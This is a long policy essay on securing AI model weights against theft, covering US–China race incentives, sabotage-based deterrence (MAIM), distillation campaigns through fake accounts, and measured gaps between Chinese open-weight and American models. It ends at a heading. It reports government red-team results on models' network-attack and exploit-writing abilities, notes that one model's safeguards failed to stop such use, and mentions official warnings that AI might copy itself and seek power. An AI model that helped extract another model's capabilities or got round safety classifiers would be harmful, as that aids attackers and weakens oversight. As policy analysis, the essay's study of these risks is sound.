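The main reason to spend heavily on stopping distillation is to protect the national lead. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The same goal supports restricting access by nationality. Such rules might stop some Chinese spies, but they would not stop an American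 who published the weights on principle. Thiergart and Brundage also both warn that American AI companies depend on foreign researchers.

Only someone making the lead-time case would readily stop development while a company installs better defences. A hawk wants those defences to protect the lead over China, and stopping would lose months of it.

Only the nonproliferation case supports helping Chinese laboratories guard their weights, but such help has a precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. Brundage likewise notes that countries with better nuclear security help others protect their stockpiles, because almost nobody gains from an unsecured bomb.

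## Whether secure weights make the US–China race worse

Some people who worry about AI safety think weak security may slow the race between the US and China. A country that expects its rival to steal its best model gains less by building that model first, so it has less reason to hurry. If they are right, better security could speed up the race, which most safety advocates want to slow down.

A separate worry is that Chinese leaders may race harder if American officials say they are guarding weights to beat China, even if the same measures, explained differently, would not have troubled them. Justifying a policy as a way to beat a rival to advanced AI is called race framing. A government can drop this framing without weakening its security, but that won't help if the security itself encourages racing.

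### Why theft might discourage racing

Suppose the United States and China are competing to build a model so powerful that sole possession of it would decide their rivalry. If the winner keeps the model to itself, its payoff is 60 and the loser's is −40. If the loser quickly steals a copy, both get 0. When the probability of such a theft is q, the winner's expected payoff is 60(1 − q) and the loser's is −40(1 − q), a difference of 100(1 − q). In general, the difference is D(1 − q), where D is the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs without theft.

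When q is 0.8, the winner expects 12 and the loser −8, so winning is worth 20 more than losing. If better security cuts q to 0.2, the winner expects 48 and the loser −32. The difference rises to 80, so both countries have more at stake.

That calculation assumes that both countries improve their security. The table adds the case in which only the United States does.

| Chance that the loser steals the winner's model | US gain from winning rather than losing | China's gain from winning rather than losing |
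|---|---|---|
| 80%, whoever wins | 20 | 20 |
| 20% if the US wins, 80% if China wins | 56 | 44 |
| 20%, whoever wins | 80 | 80 |

In the middle row, China's gain more than doubles, even though its own security hasn't changed, because it can no longer count on copying the American model if it loses. These scores are invented, and a bigger gain need not produce a proportionally bigger effort. A country that already uses every advanced chip it can get may have little room to speed up.

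In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan considers two extreme cases. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only a group willing to fund AGI as philanthropy would build it. If nobody could steal a model, whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race. Jordan leaves misuse out of this argument and accepts that the case for better security is much stronger for someone who mainly fears misuse.

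He also noticed a problem with his own reasoning. He thought states could almost certainly steal models from the leading companies, so investors should have expected several governments to take any AGI as soon as it existed. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI.

One possible explanation is that investors worry about losing customers, and a foreign spy agency doesn't usually take a company's customers. A company can therefore make money from a model that a foreign government also has. The formula fits a government seeking military superiority better than a company seeking sales, and so far companies have made most of the decisions about how fast to develop AI.

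The risk of theft also can't slow a country down unless its leaders foresee it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players act out a race to advanced AI. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Players often stole in secret, and the victims frequently learned only late in the game that their earlier successes might count for nothing. The players were not heads of government, but a real leader could also fail to foresee theft.

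The formula also assumes that the theft ends the race. That may be reasonable for a model that decides the rivalry, but a country that steals an earlier model can use it to speed up its own research, as Y does in tlevin's example. Thefts of earlier models would therefore speed up the race, though the fear of losing the decisive model might slow it.

The likely order of events combines the bad effects. Security is weak now and should improve as models become more valuable. A rival might steal a model that speeds up its research and then be unable to steal the decisive one, which is roughly what happens in Greenblatt's example. Both sides would be moving faster, and the winner would keep the whole advantage. Someone who accepts both arguments should worry most about strong security that arrives late.

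### What a rival cannot see

Habryka gives more weight to another reason for doubting that security helps. He thinks a race gets worse when a country fears that its rival has a decisive model but cannot check whether it does, and stealing the model is one way to check.

In his illustration, two countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. That fear leads both to invest more, and each responds to the other's extra investment by adding to its own. He compared this with nuclear weapons, where rivals who can count each other's warheads find it easier to stop building more. He guessed that the most stable arrangement would let major nations access competing models, but he was not confident, and said he didn't know whether protecting models would make racing better or worse overall.

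Another participant in that discussion answered that counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country any warheads, but stealing a model to inspect it does give the country the model. The model can help build its successor, which a warhead can't. Extra warheads also add little once a country has several thousand, whereas a country that obtained a powerful model and chose not to improve it might give its rival a huge advantage.

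A spy can also learn a lot about a model without taking it. A cap on outgoing data might delay the theft of a weights file for weeks, but a summary of test results would get through almost instantly. The summary is less convincing than a working copy, which the thief can test, but a foreign government could still learn from it roughly how far its rival had got. To prevent that, a company would also have to lock down its researchers' documents and conversations, as in the strictest measures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for algorithmic secrets. Habryka's argument is therefore stronger against that kind of secrecy than against guarding the weights.

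A developer could instead let its rival use the model through a service. Habryka objected that the rival could not be sure it was using the developer's best model, or that the developer had not weakened it on purpose. He thought a way to verify both would bring many of the benefits of access without a theft.

### Agreements may need secure weights

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how countries might test each other's models using confidential computing, with hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. The inspecting country would get its test results without seeing the weights. The developer would also have to show that the tested code and weights were the ones it used in training or in its service.

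This deals with much of Habryka's objection, though a country could still hide a better model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Even with secure chips, current tests can't establish many of the properties governments would most want to know about.

An agreement about how countries may use their models depends more directly on secure weights, because inspectors have to monitor every running copy, and a stolen copy would run somewhere they were not watching. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. A government is also unlikely to give foreign inspectors access to its best model if they could steal it.

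Limits on training would raise a similar problem. A data centre could record what its chips had done, and inspectors could rerun some of the jobs to check that the record was true. But those jobs contain secrets, so the inspectors would need a second data centre that both countries trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart say that would be hard to achieve. They think most of the methods they studied need years of development, and they list protection against weight theft among the work that has to start early. Until the technology is ready, they would rely more on physical inspections, interviews and whistleblowers.

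Secure weights could also make an agreement seem unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart noted in November 2024 that if strong chip export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the US government could control the most advanced AI through domestic rules, at least for a while. If Mahmood is right that Chinese models are now about seven months behind, domestic rules alone would not control the most advanced AI for long. An administration that preferred racing to negotiating could still use the same security to protect its lead.

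### Holding rivals back with threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to restrain a race between governments that don't trust each other. They would keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, while the major powers deterred one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

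MAIM is mainly meant to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and might take one country to superintelligence well before its rivals. A rival that saw this starting would try to disable the project. It might begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. A government that expected this response would have less reason to start. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so each country has to be able to observe and disable its rival's project.

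This makes very strong security a problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, cite "remarkably lax" security at most laboratories as one reason that states can disrupt them. They advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also fear that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

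How much near-perfect security would weaken this deterrence depends on what it protects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds power supplies and training data taken from the internet to the list of targets. A cap on outgoing data does not protect any of these targets.

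The strictest protection for weights includes isolated networks and tight limits on who may enter, which keep out saboteurs and observers as well as thieves. A rival could then lose its covert options while still having missiles, and would have to choose between accepting the other country's lead and attacking openly. It would also know less about the project when making that choice.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether AGI projects will be too secure for threats of sabotage to work. It also questions whether leaders would carry out the more violent threats, since most past sabotage took place in wartime and destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation.

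The proposal divides safety advocates over how much security to ask for. Someone who accepts MAIM would want roughly SL3, which leaves a superpower some access, while Greenblatt would want much stronger defences. A China hawk would also want much stronger defences, but only for American laboratories.

### Doubts about whether sabotage would deter anyone

If the threat of sabotage would not work, there is less to lose by securing laboratories against states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it. A developer that discovers interference in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In role-playing exercises, including one based on *AI 2027*, players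 representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed down but continued.

MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a country can't make a credible threat unless it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections for that. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor those more easily than progress in automated research.

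Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the project, so the threat of destruction gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow its research. The country would also reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

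Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming lead. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, D in the formula for racing is smaller than many people assume, and better security adds less to the incentive to race.

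In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the two countries can watch each other well enough. Counts of chips and data centres would miss an improvement in methods like the one behind DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could overlook a real breakthrough, or it could see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack by mistake. (Hendrycks edits the magazine, which published both Arnold's criticism and the reply to it.)

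Arnold adds that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from spying to overtake it. A cap on outgoing data can stop a spy from copying the weights while still letting the spy monitor progress. But a spy who learns how far a rival's research has got will often learn how it got there, and a government can't easily allow one and forbid the other.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that MAIM works only if the most important decision-makers already believe in it. It expects any such arrangement to be temporary, because hardware and methods will probably keep improving. But it accepts that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of conflict, and that deterrence could provide more time to solve technical safety problems. Safety advocates are therefore choosing between two uncertain ways to gain that time, weak security that leaves rivals able to interrupt each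 other or strong security that may let the leader slow down, alone or under an agreement.

### How Beijing has responded

During 2026 both governments tightened control over advanced AI. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, with possible sanctions.

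Chinese officials were considering restrictions of their own. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. One unnamed source said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. It was unclear when or whether the restrictions would take effect.

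In September, China rejected American accusations of distillation and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to "contain" Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). This is the clearest sign that American motives matter to Beijing. But the threat was about distillation and possible American penalties, not the protection of American weights. Beijing could hardly object to the United States protecting its weights while China was considering tougher laws against the theft of its own technology.

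China went further on 16 October, when two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of export controls. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), 23 are in AI. The controls would cover the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. For models trained on data that China considers important, the threshold would be either at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

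The draft was open to comment for a month, but exporters of the listed technologies had to register their deals immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests that officials want better information before they decide what to license.

These steps could be a response to American talk of a race, but there are other plausible explanations, such as fear of what American models can do. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That danger would worry him whatever American politicians said about winning a race.

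Another reason is commercial and diplomatic leverage. ChinaTalk describes the export list as technologies that other countries depend on China for, which Beijing can therefore use against them. The October draft also covers solar power and biotechnology, where the American argument about superintelligence doesn't apply.

The Commerce Ministry gave safety as its reason, saying it wanted to stop non-state actors from misusing AI against critical infrastructure and to keep AI under human control. This concern was not new, though governments often give respectable reasons for trade restrictions. A framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator in September 2024 warned that future AI might copy itself and seek power, and the regulator expanded the warning a year later. Neither warning could have been a reaction to anything American officials did in 2026.

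The October draft came three days before the State Department's sanctions in the Ding case, so it was not a reply to them, but the order of events rules out little else. A 2020 case gives better evidence of a reaction. China added algorithms to its export list that year after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Even then, Beijing was responding to a specific demand, not to talk of a race.

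To isolate the effect of framing security as a race, researchers would want to compare Beijing's reactions to the same American security measure under two different justifications. No such comparison exists, because American officials regularly mention China when they defend these policies and chip export controls were a source of tension throughout.

Talk of a race has not prevented negotiations. Less than two weeks after Trump said he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China, he and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US government announced it on 25 September. The two countries also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents and planned another exchange by November. The US called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI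 Dialogue". The decision to hold talks would fit both a hawk's argument that American strength made China willing to negotiate and a safety advocate's argument that the countries would have agreed to more without the rivalry.

An American official who wanted to avoid describing AI as a race with China could say that weight security is meant to keep dangerous AI from non-state actors, the reason China's Commerce Ministry gave for its export controls. The weights would be just as secure, though this argument might win fewer votes in Congress. Chinese leaders might not believe it, especially while the United States restricted their access to chips. Even if they did, they would know they could no longer count on stealing the American model if they fell behind.

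## What competitive Chinese open-weight models do to each case

China may have less reason to steal an American model than proponents of the race argument assume, because Chinese companies already build models that are only months behind. Most of these companies also publish their weights, so criminals and terrorists can download a capable model without stealing one. How much a thief would still gain depends on how far behind the Chinese models are and what they can't yet do.

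### The models of 2026

DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April 2026, and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, followed with GLM-5.2 in June. According to The Cipher Brief, David Sacks then said on a podcast that a Chinese open-weight model was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic".

Sacks was right about some kinds of coding. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 and every version of Claude Opus 4 on a leaderboard where people vote on models' web development, and only Fable 5 did better. But on an index of nine tests of economically useful work from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 scored 51, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. Limiting the comparison to models "currently available" may also have made the Chinese model look better. Anthropic had shut off Fable 5, its best public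 model, after the Commerce Department's order and restored it on 1 July, so if Sacks spoke before then, his comparison left it out.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights soon afterwards. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the parts of a website that users see. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for general text and cost 40 per cent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

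### How many months behind

Most other estimates of the gap are much longer than a couple of weeks, and they differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI compares countries in one estimate and open-weight with closed models in another, using an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, uses tests in five subjects. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks up when a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a more recent comparison by Epoch AI.

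| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
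| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | Late 2026 | About 6.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | November and December 2026 | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |

A China hawk needs to know how far apart American and Chinese models are, while someone who worries about terrorists needs to know how far apart closed models are from those anyone can download. The two gaps have been similar in 2026 because the best open-weight models have been Chinese. They could start to differ if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, or if American companies published more of theirs. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December, was about six months behind on Raschka's measure.

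How far V4 Pro appears to trail the American frontier depends heavily on the tests used. On DeepSeek's own figures, it was about two months behind. CAISI put it about eight months behind, using tests it had chosen in advance, two of which were not public. On a well-known public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen, so CAISI's estimate probably better reflects how V4 Pro would do on unfamiliar work.

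New models also arrive in jumps, which makes a gap in months hard to define. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a lagging model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. Comparing it with the next leader above it understates the gap, and comparing it with the one below overstates it. Raschka compares each model with the first closed model that equalled or beat it, so his figures probably understate the gap. He adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

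Gaps in scores can mislead too. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. By late November, the Artificial Analysis index scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, though these scores partly reflect changes to the firm's tests. Neither gap measures how long China would need to catch up.

Excluding DeepSeek's own figures and the claim of a couple of weeks, estimates of the gap for 2026 range from about two to eight months. It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by July. Tom's Hardware suggests the general gap could widen to nine months, because Chinese developers are finding it harder to rent American chips abroad and to copy American models. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November suggests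 the gap may not be widening.

### What a theft still saves

Stealing a model saves China at most the time it would have needed to match that model, minus the time it takes to steal the file and get it running. If the gap is 6.5 months, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and the theft and setup take two, China gets the model 4.5 months before it would have had its own equivalent. If the gap is only three months, the theft saves one month. The two-month figure is only an illustration, but the cap on outgoing data described earlier could by itself take up most of the first month.

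A terrorist group doesn't build models, so without a theft it has to wait for somebody to publish an equivalent. Given Epoch AI's four-month average and the same two-month delay, a theft would save the group two months. If nobody published strong models, a theft might save it years.

A thief gains more from an unreleased model. If American developers finish a model three months before they release it, and China steals it immediately, China would otherwise have had to close a gap of 9.5 months instead of 6.5. With the two-month delay subtracted, the theft saves China 7.5 months.

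The gain is larger still if the stolen model speeds up AI research. Suppose it doubles the speed of Chinese research. In the 4.5 months before China would have had its own equivalent, its researchers do work that would otherwise have taken nine months, which puts them 4.5 months ahead of where they would have been. China keeps the results of this extra research even after it can match the model, when an ordinary stolen model would have no further value. A shortage of chips would reduce the gain, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

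A Chinese model is often not a full substitute for the American one, even with the same overall score, partly because of how Chinese companies may have built their models. These calculations leave out that difference.

### What is known about distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

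Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models through fake accounts. In February it accused three Chinese companies of doing so on very different scales. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for about 1 per cent. OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek of using third-party services to hide where its requests came from.

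In June, Anthropic wrote to senators that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* that the operators were after Claude's skills in software engineering and in planning and carrying out long tasks. 80,000 Hours attributes a much higher figure to Anthropic, more than 151 million messages from Alibaba in three months, but the two figures may cover different periods or count messages differently.

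The June figures help explain why such campaigns are hard to stop. Spread evenly over 45 days, they come to about 26 exchanges a day per account, which an ordinary customer might easily send. A limit low enough to block that volume would also drive away paying users.

The US government has made the same accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States had evidence of "industrial-scale" campaigns, mainly by entities in China. In a memo, his office promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them improve their defences and look for ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, but it announced no sanctions. The National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI followed in September with their warning about six Chinese companies.

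The Chinese government rejected the accusations that month. Several leading Chinese developers also deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

The public evidence that people linked to Chinese developers collected answers from American companies' models on a large scale, and hid who they were, is fairly strong, because the companies can see how many requests an account sends and often where they come from. But this evidence depends mostly on company records that outsiders can't check, and the companies compete with the developers they accuse. The evidence about how much the answers improved Chinese models is much weaker, because the American companies can't see what happens to the answers.

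80,000 Hours cites an estimate that, judging by computing power alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind, twice the gap it reports. It also cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that distillation closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips. But better methods, among other things, could explain part of the difference. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work, and notes that the first GLM model dates from 2021.

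It isn't clear that distillation breaks any law. It's also unclear whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes that American export controls don't cover large-scale distillation by foreign companies. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful copying, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. OpenAI also signed, months after accusing DeepSeek of distillation.

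### Why a copied model is not a stolen one

Weight security does not stop distillation, which works through the service a company sells. But a distiller can copy only the service's outputs. Fable 5's classifiers may block the model's best answers about hacking, whereas someone who steals the weights gets everything the model can do. This may be one reason Kimi K3 is much better at building websites than at breaking into computers. The Decoder also suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing cyberattacks.

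Distilled models may also have broader weaknesses. The LessWrong post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that they do well on common tasks and on anything resembling a standard test, but worse on unusual tasks. If so, test scores make the Chinese models look closer to the American ones than they are, and a theft would save somewhat more than the sums above suggest. The post also raises the plausible but unproven suspicion that Z.ai relied heavily on Claude.

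### The national-lead case shifts to outputs and unreleased models

If distillation accounts for about half of China's catching up, a hawk who supports only weight security is addressing the smaller problem. American companies have started to act against distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Companies also hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that this is causing difficulties for DeepSeek.

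Preventing distillation would make weight theft more attractive. If companies stopped distillation entirely and the gap grew to 13 months, stealing a released model would save China 11 months instead of 4.5, assuming the same two-month delay. A hawk should therefore treat output controls and weight security as complements, and expect more attempted thefts if those controls work.

Francis (2026), who runs a company that makes AI for police forces, goes further in an essay for Palladium magazine. He asks whether the United States should sell its best models at all if foreign developers can distil any model on sale. He would keep the most capable for the government and its partners and let the public have weaker versions. He is most concerned about models that build their own successors, because he thinks the first country to have them could gain a permanent advantage.

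A developer that doesn't sell its best model loses the income that pays for the next one. Francis thinks free Chinese models could cause the same loss, because a company that runs someone else's published model doesn't have to recover its training cost. He therefore suggests that the US government help pay for new models. Other countries would have to trust Washington with capabilities they could not examine, and American companies outside the chosen group would not have access to them.

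His plan depends heavily on weight security. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, so theft would be the main way to get it, and the stolen model would have no Chinese equivalent. The national-lead case therefore weakens for the models on sale and strengthens for a smaller number of files inside the companies.

### A shorter lead to spend on safety

Strong Chinese models also leave developers less time for safety work, and weight security can only protect the lead those developers have. If the estimates of distillation's effect are right, though, stopping distillation could double that time.

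In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes hearing much the same argument in Washington. Several people said that stricter chip controls and better defences against distillation would put the United States further ahead, letting it slow down more comfortably. None of them had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough.

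Qian suspects that no lead would satisfy China hawks. Tests have repeatedly shown China to be months behind, but American commentators have kept describing it as about to catch up, often because of its electricity supply or its engineers. Qian thinks fear of losing the race makes people look for signs that China is catching up, and that a larger lead won't remove the fear. If so, better security might lengthen the lead without persuading anyone to use the extra time for safety, and safety advocates would need a commitment to slow down at an agreed point.

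### Capabilities that are public and capabilities that are not

The nonproliferation case is weaker for anything a criminal can already download. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, British and American government testers examined which hacking skills it would make public and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a test AISI also used for Mythos Preview. It took over the whole network in 1 of 10 attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable took over the whole network in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the testers from using Kimi K3 for these attacks.

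A one-in-ten success rate could be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which victim he gets. If he attacked ten similar networks and the attempts were independent, he would have about a 65 per cent chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real networks would often be harder to attack than the simulated one.

Cost would not stop him. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are far below the $1,000 to $5,000 calculated earlier from Fable 5's list prices. Much of the difference is probably due to discounts for text a model has already processed, since DeepSeek charges less than a hundredth of its normal price for such text.

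Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models at writing new attacks. The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that let an intruder run any program on the target computer, the worst outcome for a victim, while Kimi K3 did this for none. The test was preliminary and covered one kind of software, but it shows that models with similar scores on general tests can differ greatly in a dangerous skill.

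There is now little nonproliferation reason to guard an American model that hacks only as well as Claude Opus 4.6, since GLM-5.2 does about as well on AISI's tests of individual skills. The reason remains strong for a model that can write the attacks Kimi K3 could not. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. A thief who published one of those closed models would end that preparation time immediately.

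AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other dangers, so a safety advocate who mainly fears an engineered pandemic can't use them to judge how much Chinese open-weight models have weakened the case for guarding American ones.

### American limits on Chinese models

Most proposals in Washington would restrict Americans' use of Chinese models or punish Chinese companies for copying American ones. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the CHINA FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The bill went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would, as introduced, bar agencies from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without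 approval from Congress and the White House budget office, MeriTalk reported.

In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader break with China on AI. His bill would ban all imports of AI technology from China, exports of it to China, and joint research with Chinese companies, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

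Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets distillation. According to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), a draft would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy the outputs of American models and consider sanctions against them. The draft would not restrict open-weight models.

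After Kimi K3 came out, the White House reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models. CEPA describes the aim as protecting American companies from competition. Anthropic opposed a ban, but wanted the government to curb large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, from any country, with open or closed weights. The companies that signed the letter on distillation also rejected a ban. They argued that open models let more people find and fix problems, and that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches.

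Francis thinks a complete ban on Chinese open-weight models is close to impossible, because people can get the files over the internet. He expects that officials could instead pressure large companies to avoid foreign models, which would preserve a market for American developers. For a hawk, sales in that market could help pay for the next American model, and keeping Chinese software out of government offices could reduce the risk of tampering.

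None of these measures would do much for nonproliferation. A criminal willing to break into a hospital's network will not obey a rule against downloading a model, and a terrorist abroad isn't subject to it. China's own draft export controls might do more. If Chinese officials applied them to new open-weight releases, fewer dangerous models would become public. Criminals would then have more reason to want a stolen American model, because they could no longer wait a few months and download a Chinese one.

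## Promoting American open-weight models while locking down frontier weights

The United States could also respond to Chinese open-weight models by publishing better ones. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July, called for "leading open models founded on American values". It also recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies help developers "actively protect AI innovations from security risks" such as hackers and disloyal employees. Under both recommendations, the government would encourage some developers to release their weights while helping others secure theirs.

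The two aims are compatible if they apply to different models. The plan mostly lets developers decide whether to publish their weights, but they have that choice only while the weights are secure, since a thief could post them online. The plan doesn't set a capability level above which a model should stay closed, so it doesn't help when a developer wants to publish a model that others consider too dangerous.

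The plan is also stricter about the government's own security than about the companies'. It calls for data centres for military and intelligence work that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's SL5. It offers to collaborate with commercial developers but sets no security standard for them.

### The case for publishing

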